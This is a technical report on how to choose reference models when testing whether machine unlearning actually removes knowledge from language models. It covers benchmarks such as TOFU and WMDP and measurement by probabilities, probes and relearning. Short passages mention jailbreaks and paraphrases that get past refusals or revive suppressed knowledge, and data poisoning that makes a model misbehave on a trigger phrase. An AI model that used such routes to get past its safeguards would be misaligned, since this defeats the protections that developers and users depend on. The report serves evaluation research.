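# Choosing reference models when measuring whether a model still knows something

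## What it means to say that a model still knows something

A reference model is the model with which researchers compare another one to judge how much it knows. Researchers need one mostly in machine unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained AI model, and in data filtering, which aims to keep the knowledge out from the start. In both cases they have to check whether the knowledge is absent, but they can't look up a fact in a language model, because it consists of billions of numbers (its weights) that training has adjusted to predict text. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that a model, unlike a database, has no entry for a person or a book that an engineer could find and delete. Researchers therefore take the same measurement on the model and on a reference model and compare the results, so their choice of reference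 model can decide what they conclude.

The oldest motive for removing knowledge is privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on that data, though lawyers still dispute this. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it generated the home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. Copyright holders have a similar complaint when a model reproduces their books. Developers also worry that a model's knowledge of subjects such as virus engineering might help somebody build a weapon. Their main safeguard is to train models to refuse, but users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. *The WMDP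 Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning on the ground that a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge that has been removed from it.

### Why a wrong answer does not show ignorance

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the steps:

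P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

Suppose a developer has put a biography of Carmen Montenegro, an invented novelist, into a model's training data. The model is asked which genre Montenegro mostly writes in, and the right answer is historical fiction. If the model assigns "Historical" a probability of 0.30 and then assigns "Fiction" 0.95 as the next word, the probability of the whole answer is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives −1.204 − 0.051 = −1.255. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

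A user sees only the output text, not these probabilities. If "Contemporary" has a probability of 0.35 at the first step and the system always picks the most likely token, the model answers wrongly every time. Yet the correct answer's probability of 0.285 may be far higher than it would be in a model that had never been trained on text about Montenegro. A wrong answer shows only that another token ranked higher at some step.

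*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each right answer to a question with each wrong one and defines the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which it scores the right answer higher. With two phrasings of "historical fiction" and three wrong genres there are six pairs, so a model that orders five of them correctly has a knowledge score of 0.83 for that question. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a small classifier that reads its internal computations. The paper tested three openly available models that nobody had tried to make forget anything, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the models had 40% more knowledge by the internal score than by the best output score. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. In 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked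 the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

A refusal is even weaker evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. Training a model to reply "I don't know" makes that reply the most likely one and may change nothing else. Small changes to a question can be enough to get past the refusal. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which simply paraphrasing the input raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

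### Removal and suppression

Knowledge can disappear from a model's answers through removal, where the weights no longer carry the influence of the material, or through suppression, where the knowledge remains in the weights but is hard to elicit. Suppression is enough for some purposes. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for reserving the word "unlearning" for removal, but grants that a developer who cares only about what users can get out of a deployed system may need nothing more than suppression. Suppression is not enough where the law or a contract requires the influence of the data to be removed, or where somebody else can train the model further.

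Three families of unlearning method recur in the literature:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that each step makes the text less likely.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes in the same direction but eases off on text that has already become unlikely, which makes it slower to wreck the model.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations off course when it reads hazardous text and holds them steady on harmless text.

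Jang and colleagues brought gradient ascent to language models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) devised NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization* after seeing gradient ascent make models produce gibberish. Li and colleagues developed RMU.

Researchers have to measure whether any of these methods removes knowledge or suppresses it, because the methods' labels are unreliable. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, treats gradient ascent as the typical method for attempting removal, while Yoon and colleagues classify it, along with NPO, as suppression. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found evidence of suppression in image classifiers. It tested 12 major unlearning methods by finding the internal features that represented a forgotten class and turning them back up while the model ran. With most of the methods, much of the "forgotten" information came back. Image classifiers are simpler than language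 models, so the proportion may not carry over, but a model can clearly pass every test of its answers and still contain the information it was meant to lose.

### The models and the test sets

Carmen Montenegro comes from TOFU, a test set that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built to study forgetting under controlled conditions. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. A researcher fine-tunes a model on these pairs (gives it a short further round of training on a small body of text) and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning.

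Suppose Montenegro is one of 20 authors to be forgotten. The 400 questions and answers about these authors are the forget set, and the other 3,600 are the retain set. This setup involves five models.

- The original model has trained on all 200 authors, Montenegro included.
- The unlearned model is the original after gradient ascent, NPO or some other procedure has worked on the forget set.
- The retrained model starts again from the beginning and follows the original recipe on everything except the forget set. It has met the other 180 authors and learned how TOFU answers are phrased, but it has never come across Montenegro.
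- A never-trained model has not seen the forget set either, but differs from the original in other ways too. Llama-2-7B as Meta released it, before anybody fine-tuned it on TOFU, is an example: it lacks Montenegro, and it also lacks the 180 authors and the style of the answers.
- A filtered model has gone through its main training, or pretraining, on a corpus from which developers screened out documents on some subject. If Montenegro's biography were on the web, they might drop every page with the author's name on it. Pages that mention only the novels would slip through, and some harmless pages would go. A filtered model thus approximates a retrained one.

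Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because retraining guarantees only that certain documents had no influence on the model. A model that has never seen a picture of Spiderman may still draw something very like him from everything else it has learned. Retraining also takes a lot of compute for a large commercial model, because it means repeating all of pretraining. In TOFU, it takes only one more short fine-tuning run.

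The other standard test set is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Publishing questions that directly test dangerous knowledge would have helped attackers, so Li and colleagues asked specialists for questions about its precursors, neighbours and components instead. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon. They do not infer that a model with a high score is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

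Unlike TOFU, WMDP asks about subjects that models learned in pretraining, from documents that nobody has listed in full. Without an exact forget set, exact retraining is impossible, and the closest substitute is a model trained on filtered data. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability and cannot show unlearning in the strict sense. Researchers still use both benchmarks. *ICCU* (2026), for example, tests its new unlearning method on TOFU and WMDP.

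### Three measurements, none with a zero of its own

Output probabilities are the most direct thing to measure. The researcher asks about the forget set and records how probable the model makes the right answer, or uses a cruder measure, such as the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly or the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the true one. Models that have never seen the material still score above zero, so a score of zero is the wrong baseline for ignorance. Maini and colleagues measured word overlap with ROUGE, a score that runs from 0 to 1. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before training on TOFU, when it could have known nothing about TOFU's fictional authors, and 0.98 afterward. Much of a TOFU answer repeats the question, and a model can match those words without knowing the fact.

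Reducing measured knowledge further does not solve the problem. Dorna and colleagues graded models on a scale where the original scored 0 and higher numbers meant less memorized knowledge. The retrained model scored only 0.31. A variant of gradient ascent reached 0.97, but it left the model behaving quite differently from one never trained on data about the authors. Jang and colleagues had recognized early on that a comparison was needed. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model could reproduce it no better than it reproduced, on average, text it had never seen.

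The choice of reference model can change whether unlearning appears to have worked. Suppose the original model gives "Historical Fiction" a probability of 0.90 and the unlearned model gives it 0.285. Compared with the original, the probability has fallen by more than two thirds, or 1.15 nats in log-probability, and a developer could report good progress. If the retrained model gives the answer 0.10, the unlearned model is still 1.05 nats too high, and nearly half the gap between the original and retrained models remains. If the retrained model gives it 0.25, because historical fiction is a good guess, the excess is only 0.13 nats and may be noise. Maini and colleagues point out that two models retrained on the same data with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the forget set.

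A probe tests for knowledge without relying on the model's answers. It is a small classifier, often a linear one, that learns from labelled examples to predict some piece of information from the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the next token). Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP and tested them on the rest. On their unlearned models the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which the researchers took as a sign that the knowledge was not merely hidden. Chance, 25% here, is an unreliable zero point because a probe can beat it even on a model that never saw the forget set. GPT-4 was instructed to give the fictional authors in TOFU names that suited their birthplace, gender and year of birth, so a probe for Montenegro's birthplace could do fairly well from the name alone. Nor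 does a score at chance show that the knowledge is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it. When Dorna and colleagues tried probing as a stress test, all the scores were low and showed little pattern. The useful figure is the difference in score between a probe on the unlearned model and the same kind of probe on a model known to lack the information.

Relearning speed is the third measurement. The researcher trains the unlearned model a little more and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that RMU had brought down to 29.9% on the biology questions of WMDP. After further training on five examples from outside the forget set, it scored 62.4%, against 64.4% for the original. The knowledge may well have survived unlearning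 in this case, but further training can also improve a model that never had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy rose markedly on questions about other TOFU authors, whom it had never encountered. Relearning speed is therefore informative only when compared with how fast a model without the knowledge learns. If five examples lift an unlearned model by 32 points, that is strong evidence of surviving knowledge if they lift a model never trained on the material by 2 points, and almost no evidence if they lift it by 30.

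## Choosing the reference that fits the claim

Developers who say that a model has forgotten something may mean that the forget set no longer influences it, that it lacks the knowledge, that the knowledge would be hard to recover, or that it does not reveal the knowledge. Each claim needs its own comparison because one can be true while another is false. For example, if a model learned the same facts from two documents and a developer removes only one document's influence, the model can still know those facts.

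| Claim | What to compare the unlearned model with |
|---|---|
| The forget set's influence is gone | A retrained model |
| The knowledge is absent | A model that learned nothing about the subject; in practice, a filtered model whose ignorance somebody has checked |
| The knowledge is costly to get back | A model without the knowledge, after the same further training |
| The model does not disclose the knowledge | The original model, under the same questions and attacks, and a limit set in advance |

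### Influence: exact and approximate unlearning

A retrained model is the natural reference for influence, because nothing in the forget set can have affected it. Training is partly random, however, so retraining can produce many slightly different models. The formal definitions therefore compare distributions of models. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the retain set, which is D without F. Let U be the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure and M the model that comes out of retraining on R. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and F,

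distribution of U = distribution of M

Under this definition, the procedure produces each possible model exactly as often as retraining would. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) gave an early version of the definition for deleting a single data point. It likened retraining to the one-time pad, a cipher that is perfectly secure but too cumbersome to use.

Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality to

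Dist(U, M) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of the distance between two distributions and τ is the distance that one is willing to tolerate. Yoon and colleagues allow Dist to compare either the models' weights or their outputs. The most common version is (ε, δ)-unlearning, which requires, for every set S of possible models,

P(U in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M in S) + δ

P(M in S) ≤ e^ε × P(U in S) + δ

In words, no property may be much more common or much rarer among unlearned models than among retrained ones. ε limits the ratio between the two frequencies, and δ allows a small extra difference. Suppose that 10% of retrained models give the right answer about Carmen Montenegro's genre a probability above 0.2. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is 1.105, so between 9.0% and 11.1% of unlearned models may do the same. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. The idea comes from differential privacy,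 which limits how much one person's data can change a published result, and *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) was among the works that applied it to deletion.

The definition is strict enough to show that many methods fail. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, repeatedly trained a model on a random half of a pool of data, made it unlearn that half, and tried to tell from the unlearned model which data it had seen. The better the guesses, the larger ε must be. The lower bounds on ε were very small for methods with a mathematical proof, but often exceeded 50 or 60 for methods without one, such as gradient ascent. At ε = 50 the permitted ratio is about 5 × 10²¹, which is effectively no guarantee. A small lower bound is weaker evidence, because a better guesser might have raised it. The proofs are also hard to extend to language models, since most assume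 a much simpler training problem.

Showing that one unlearned model has weights close to those of one retrained model is not enough to establish unlearning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that training on two datasets with no example in common can lead to practically identical weights. In that case, no one can tell from the weights alone which data produced them, and the paper concludes that a model's owner must provide auditable evidence of the procedure.

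All these definitions also require someone to have listed the forget set. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete a person's pictures covers family photographs or photographs with the person in the background. The retrained model differs depending on the answer.

### Should "unlearning" mean only this?

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removal, which they define as indistinguishability from retraining. Their main reason is that a forget set is a definite part of the training data, whereas most other requests to forget depend on somebody's policy. A model that must forget how to make bombs might have to withhold only the instructions, or much of ordinary chemistry as well. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital.

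They also object to treating a lower score as always better, because a model that refuses every question then beats one that behaves like the retrained model. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, measured how misleading a lower score can be. They fine-tuned models that answer multiple-choice questions about images on 1,000 questions, 100 of which were the forget set. The original models answered 95–100% of the forget questions correctly, and models retrained without those questions still answered 77–85% correctly, so perfect unlearning would have left most of the answers right. On one benchmark, training on random wrong answers gave the lowest accuracy on the forget set at every learning rate. At the highest learning rate, it also left the model farthest from the retrained one and ruined its performance on the retain set. Cho, Hwang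 and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, report a similar result on TOFU, where many methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual measures had moved the model farther from the retrained one than it was before unlearning.

Of the four benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues examine, only TOFU makes the retrained model central. Its "forget quality" score tests whether the probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones follows the same distribution in the unlearned and retrained models. Some later papers use TOFU's questions without the retrained model and count unlearning as successful if the answer no longer appears. MUSE, which has six criteria, uses a retrained model to judge privacy leakage, but for memorized passages and facts it counts a lower ROUGE score as better. RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model. RWKU tests the forgetting of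 real-world knowledge with a wide range of prompts and attacks, and Yoon and colleagues interpret it as measuring how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

They answer five objections. One is that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model. They reply that the expense does not change what the claim means, and that a developer can either name a substitute for the retrained model and say what it approximates, or make a more modest claim. Another is that a model has forgotten enough if it never outputs the information. They accept this only in the cases noted earlier, where exposure is the sole worry. They agree that removing knowledge for policy reasons is valuable, but ask that it have another name, since results are hard to compare when each developer draws the boundary differently. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data" and "behavior",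 provided that each qualifier has its own reference and standard of evidence.

The remaining objection is that a retrained model may not be what anybody wants. It may make up answers about the removed material, or answer correctly because a duplicate remains elsewhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning is meant only to remove the data's influence, not to ensure that the model answers accurately or stays silent. This definition is consistent, but someone worried about what a model can do may need a different reference.

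Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, draw nearly the same distinction but reverse the terms. They call matching the retrained model "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior. Because two position papers from the same year define "unlearning" differently, readers of an unlearning paper are better off checking its reference model than relying on its title.

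### When the retrained model still knows

In safety work, the forget set is usually only a sample of what the developer wants to remove. A developer might collect some papers on virus engineering but hope to remove everything the model knows about the subject, including what it learned from other papers. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore define the target as a model retrained without any of the training examples of the concept, including those outside the forget set. They illustrate the difference with a model that recognizes shapes. The forget set holds one star and two circles, and the rest of the data has many circles but few stars. A model retrained without the forget set gets the star wrong but the circles right, because it learned about circles from the remaining data. If no single document in a forget set made much difference, the retrained model is almost the same as the original,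 so leaving the original unchanged would count as perfect removal of influence even though it would be as dangerous as before.

The same mismatch affects the choice of test. A membership inference attack uses a model's behavior to infer whether a given text was in its training data. If the attack fails on every text in the forget set, that is evidence about those texts' influence on the model, but not evidence that the knowledge is absent, because the model may have learned the same things from similar texts.

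Even removing every text on a subject may not be enough. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model could rebuild a chemical synthesis route or a hacking skill by combining harmless things it still knows. Bogen and colleagues point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Something like their Spiderman problem has happened with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the data included people's own photographs of him.

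To show that a model lacks some knowledge, a developer needs a reference model that tests have shown to lack it too. Filtered models are the usual candidates, but the developer first has to measure what they still know. For some abilities there may be no suitable reference. Triantafillou and colleagues set aside abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model can learn from so many kinds of example that no natural subset of the data accounts for them.

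### When the retrained model knows better

Matching a retrained model can also mean gaining knowledge. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) built a forget set out of falsehoods. They started with Llama-3 8B, which correctly answered 65.8% of questions on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They then trained it on passages that GPT-4 had written around false facts, for instance that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In one version, each passage mixed five falsehoods about a person with four true facts about unrelated subjects, and accuracy fell to 45.7%. This corrupted model serves as the original model, since it has trained on everything. The false passages made up the whole of the last training stage, so the Llama-3 they started with serves as the retrained model, and no retraining was needed.

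After unlearning with NPO, accuracy rose to 63.4%, close to its level before the corruption. After gradient ascent, it fell further, to 35.3%. A test for the planted falsehoods alone would have missed most of this difference. Among the questions that Llama-3 had answered correctly and the corrupted model had not, gradient ascent removed the planted answer in 88% of cases and NPO in 94%. But NPO restored the right answer in 73% of cases and gradient ascent in only 21%. In most of the other cases, gradient ascent replaced one wrong answer with another.

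NPO used no documents containing the correct facts, so those facts were apparently still in the corrupted model. NPO could not always recover them. When the researchers replaced other people's names with five of the famous names throughout a set of Wikipedia passages, accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. None of the three methods they tried raised it above 32.4%.

The forget set can also influence a model beyond the examples in it. Yoon and colleagues call a skill or habit that plausibly comes from this wider influence a derived capability. They imagine a company that trains a model on mathematical solutions copied from another company's model without permission, and must later remove their influence. Unlearning must do more than make the model fail on the copied problems. If the solutions made it better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would lack that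 improvement, and the unlearned model should lack it too. Researchers can test both models on new problems. If the unlearned model solves more of them, some influence probably remains. If the retrained model is just as good, unlearning should leave the skill alone. A company that wants to delete the solutions but keep the improvement they caused wants something other than removing their influence.

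Poisoned data are a clearer case. An attacker plants them to change the model's behavior, perhaps by making it misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, so it hardly matters whether the model can repeat the planted examples. Yoon and colleagues cite work by Pawelczyk and others in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behavior.

### Recovery and disclosure

Two models can give nearly the same answers and differ greatly in how fast they relearn. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. (They call the bilingual model the "reference model" and the English-only model the "oracle", the reverse of how this report usually uses "reference".) They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until their outputs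 were almost identical. When both models were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

If Dist compares outputs, the imitator would count as approximately unlearned on those texts. It would fail a strict (ε, δ) test on the weights, because that definition covers every test one could run on the model, including relearning. A developer who claims that knowledge is hard to recover therefore has to run the relearning test. The absolute effort matters as well as the comparison with the reference model, because if a model without the knowledge can learn it in an afternoon, an unlearned model that takes just as long will not delay an attacker much.

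A developer who claims that users cannot extract the information does not need a retrained model to test that claim. The developer can put the same questions, paraphrases and jailbreaks to the original and unlearned models, and check the results against a limit chosen beforehand. A retrained model might even exceed that limit. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can produce a phone number that was never in its training data, and can infer somebody's state of health from data about similar people and a few details in the prompt. The law sometimes requires only non-disclosure. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain links out of search results in the member states, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. But suppressing the output may not address a complaint that a company trained on somebody's data without consent.

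Non-disclosure is also a claim about a whole system. A filter that blocks certain outputs can help make it true, even though the filter may need to recognize the material it blocks. The claim does not carry over to a model whose weights anyone can download, because people can run it without the filter.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose that a model answers 64% of a set of four-option questions about a hazardous subject correctly, and 30% after unlearning. A model retrained without the forget set scores 40%, because textbooks in the retain set cover part of the subject. The numbers are hypothetical. One way to express what is left is the residual fraction:

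residual fraction = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

It is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model matches the reference. A negative value means that the model has gone past the reference. The two obvious choices give very different results:

- Against chance, at 25%, it is (30 − 25) / (64 − 25) = 5/39, or about 0.13.
- Against the retrained model, at 40%, it is (30 − 40) / (64 − 40) = −10/24, or about −0.42.

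The figure of 0.13 means that the model has lost 87% of its lead over guessing on these questions, asked in this way. That supports a narrow claim of non-disclosure, which the developer would still have to test with other prompts. It does not show that the knowledge is absent, because the RMU model that recovered after five training examples had also scored about 30%. It also provides no evidence about influence, because the 25% reference is a guesser's score, not a retrained model's.

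The figure of −0.42 counts against the claim that the influence is gone. The unlearned model is 10 points away from the retrained model it should resemble, which is probably more than retraining noise can explain if the test has many questions. The figure may be negative because the procedure damaged the model's ability to answer questions on the subject but left the knowledge in the weights. For a safety team, falling below the retrained model isn't a fault in itself, because the retrained model still knows part of the hazardous subject. To claim that the knowledge is absent, the team would need the score of a model known to lack the subject, and neither 25% nor 40% can substitute for that score. Neither fraction measures how hard the knowledge would be to recover, because nobody has tried to recover it.

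If the unlearned model had scored 40% instead, its residual fraction would be 0 against the retrained model and 0.38 against chance. Someone handling a deletion request could count that as complete success on this test, while a biosecurity team would see that more than a third of the dangerous advantage remained.

The fraction becomes unreliable when the original and the reference score almost the same. If the retrained model scored 60%, the fraction for the same unlearned model would be −30/4, or −7.5. To avoid this, Khan and colleagues interpret unlearning scores only when the original and retrained models differ by at least 15 points. They dropped one benchmark because the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions and the retrained model 6.2%.

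The formula also works when the reference scores higher than the original, as in the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues. With Llama-3 before the corruption as the reference, NPO leaves a residual fraction of 0.12. Gradient ascent leaves 1.52, which means the model's score ended up about 1.5 times as far from the uncorrupted score as the falsehoods had moved it.

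## Building a retrained or never-trained model

The reference score in the residual fraction comes from an actual model that somebody must train or find. Ideally, this model would differ from the original only in never having seen the forget set. Substitutes that are easier to obtain differ in other ways too, which can distort the result. If the reference model has too much knowledge of the forget set, the unlearned model appears to have forgotten more than it has. The residual fraction can also count the unlearned model's general ability and good guesses as leftover knowledge, which happens when the reference model is too weak.

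| Reference model | What it shares with the original | What else differs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Design, recipe, retained data | Random seed, and perhaps the amount of text | Small, unless copies of the forget set remain |
| Retraining of the fine-tuning stage only | Base model, retained fine-tuning data | Little, but the base model keeps what it already knew | Unlearned model looks too clean if pretraining covered the subject |
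| Small model built for the purpose | Data and recipe | Size | Unlearned model looks too knowledgeable |
| Checkpoint from before the forget set | Design and early training | All later training | Unlearned model looks too knowledgeable |
| Another developer's model | Perhaps size and design | Data, recipe and often tokenizer | Either direction |

Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to report where the reference model came from and to match its training settings to the original's.

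### From full retraining to borrowed models

Full retraining is feasible for small models. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, keeping the data in its original order and changing only 1.8% of it. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the changes, the two models scored 55.5% and 55.2%. In a separate check of the first ten training steps, shuffling the data seemed to alter the training loss more than all the changes did. A retrained model should therefore be trained on the retained data in the original order where possible.

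They also saved compute by running ten experiments in a single training run. In one they removed 1,000 passages that the original model had memorized, and in another they added texts about fictitious subjects, such as a Martian government. The new model is the reference for the removed passages, and the original is the reference for the added texts. To check whether the experiments interfered with each other, they briefly trained a checkpoint on each experiment's data and measured the effect on the others. They found no interference, although this test did not suit the experiment with removed passages. One retraining run can probably provide a reference for several forget sets if they are small and unrelated.

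Retraining can require many runs, even with small models. For each of 45 combinations of model and random seed, *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) used a matched retrained model, plus further independent retrainings to measure retraining noise. It left larger models to future work.

Retraining only the fine-tuning stage takes much less compute. For TOFU, researchers fine-tune the same base model on 99%, 95% or 90% of the fictitious authors, which is as good as full retraining because the authors don't exist outside the dataset. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), some runs reached the best possible match with such a retrained model and then moved away from it as unlearning continued.

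The shortcut fails when the base model already knows the subject. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on novels that were also in its pretraining data, then applies unlearning to remove them. A model fine-tuned without the novels might still answer 55% of questions about them correctly. If the unlearned model scores 50%, the fine-tuning may have left no trace, but the model still knows the novels. Planting new facts avoids this problem, but recently planted facts may be easier or harder to remove than facts learned in pretraining. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) also points out that teaching a model something in order to remove it guarantees that the model has been exposed to it, but changes what the model knew before.

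A small retrained model can share the original's data and recipe, but it learns less from them. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained versions with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters and found that the effect of their changes to the training data generally grew with model size. The smallest failed even the easiest of the mathematics problems added to its training data. Comparing a large unlearned model with a small retrained one therefore mixes the effect of the forget set with the effect of size. A better design trains both an original and a retrained model at each of several sizes and compares the two within each pair. Small pairs can still underestimate how much a large model learned from the forget set. Researchers have pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, so retrained models need not be tiny.

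If the developer saved an earlier checkpoint, it can serve as a reference with no further training, and it shares the original's design, tokenizer and early training. But it lacks everything the original learned later, including retained material that would have helped it guess. It may also learn more slowly, which would make an unlearned model seem to relearn suspiciously fast by comparison. Developers can remove most of these differences by resuming from the checkpoint and completing the rest of the training recipe without the forget set. If the forget set first appeared 80% of the way through training, this takes about a fifth of the compute of a full run.

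For material scattered through pretraining, there may be no useful checkpoint. If 99 documents lie at random positions in the training order, the first comes, on average, after only 1% of training. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) notes that most benchmarks put the forget set at the end, where a strong earlier checkpoint always exists. It also found that an unlearning method using old checkpoints came close to the ideal model even when the forget set lay many tokens before the end of training. Old checkpoints can thus help with unlearning even where they would make poor reference models.

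Another developer's model is the least controlled choice, because outsiders often cannot tell whether it saw the forget set. If it did, the unlearned model can seem to have forgotten more than it has. If the other model is weaker overall, the unlearned model can seem to have forgotten less than it has. Different tokenizers also split an answer into different numbers of tokens, so researchers should compare the probability of the whole answer rather than the average per token. Borrowed models are more useful as a second check. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether passages that their retrained models could complete were memorized text or merely predictable patterns. They gave the same passages to OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and to a model they had trained on separate parts of the same web corpus.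 If those models also completed a passage, it was more likely to be a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

### Filling the gap left by the forget set

Removing the forget set shrinks the training data, so researchers can either train the reference model on less text or add replacement text. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced the removed passages with other text from the same source, after checking that the new text did not contain those passages. Liu and colleagues deleted text, and how much they removed depended on how strictly they filtered. Removing exact copies of memorized 50-token passages left 99.95% of the corpus. Removing every stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with any such passage left only 69%, or about 23 billion of 33.6 billion tokens. Without replacement text, a model trained on the smaller corpus could do worse on the forget set simply because it is a worse model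 overall.

In fine-tuning, the corresponding choice is whether to match epochs (passes through the data) or steps (updates to the weights). Suppose the original trains on TOFU's 4,000 pairs for five epochs in batches of 40, which takes 500 steps. Without 400 of the pairs, five epochs take 450 steps, so the retrained model gets 10% less training. If it trains for 500 steps instead, it sees each remaining pair 5.6 times on average and memorizes the remaining authors more thoroughly than the original did. Adding 400 pairs about 20 newly invented authors would match both numbers, but it would also teach the reference model some facts that the original lacks. For most purposes this matters little, since nobody tests the models on the new authors.

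Khan and colleagues wanted their models to memorize the content of multiple-choice answers rather than their position, so they trained the original and retrained models on four orderings of the options. They also cut the number of epochs to a quarter to keep the number of exposures the same, at about eight per question. They then took the forget questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order. On one benchmark, the unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in all the other orderings, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On a second benchmark, the figures were 9% and 7%. Without the retrained model for comparison, the 9% might also have been mistaken for surviving knowledge.

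### Copies that survive the deletion

A retrained model can still learn the forget set from copies that the developer failed to remove. Liu and colleagues pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token passages that each could complete word for word from the first half. They then removed those passages from the data and retrained from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages when only exact copies were removed, and about 1% with the five-token filter. The researchers checked a random sample of the passages that the new models could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. Many were templates, such as a genealogy site's paragraph about a surname, repeated across pages with a different name on each.

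In Bordt and Pawelczyk's version of the experiment, the retrained model completed 74.4% of the removed passages. Their corpus was six times as large and may have held more near-copies. Part of the apparent loss in such experiments also comes from selecting passages that the original model completes at one checkpoint, since even the original completes fewer of them at other checkpoints. The score of a second model trained on all the data would be a fairer baseline than 100%.

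Suppose an unlearned model completes 45% of the passages that the original model completed. Against a retrained model that completes 40%, the residual fraction is 5/60, or 0.08. Against one that was retrained with a stricter filter and completes 1%, it is 44/99, or 0.44. The first comparison suits a claim about how the exact copies on a deletion list influence the model. The second comes closer to testing a claim that the model cannot reproduce the text, although the stricter filter may also have weakened the reference model.

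Neither standard deduplication tools nor a strict rule about shared words can guarantee that a model doesn't know a text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated data memorized less overall. But deduplication did not help with sequences that had appeared more than about 100 times in the original data, perhaps because it missed some near-copies. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for their models to have seen and fine-tuned the models on garbled versions, made for instance by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then complete one of the original texts word for word.

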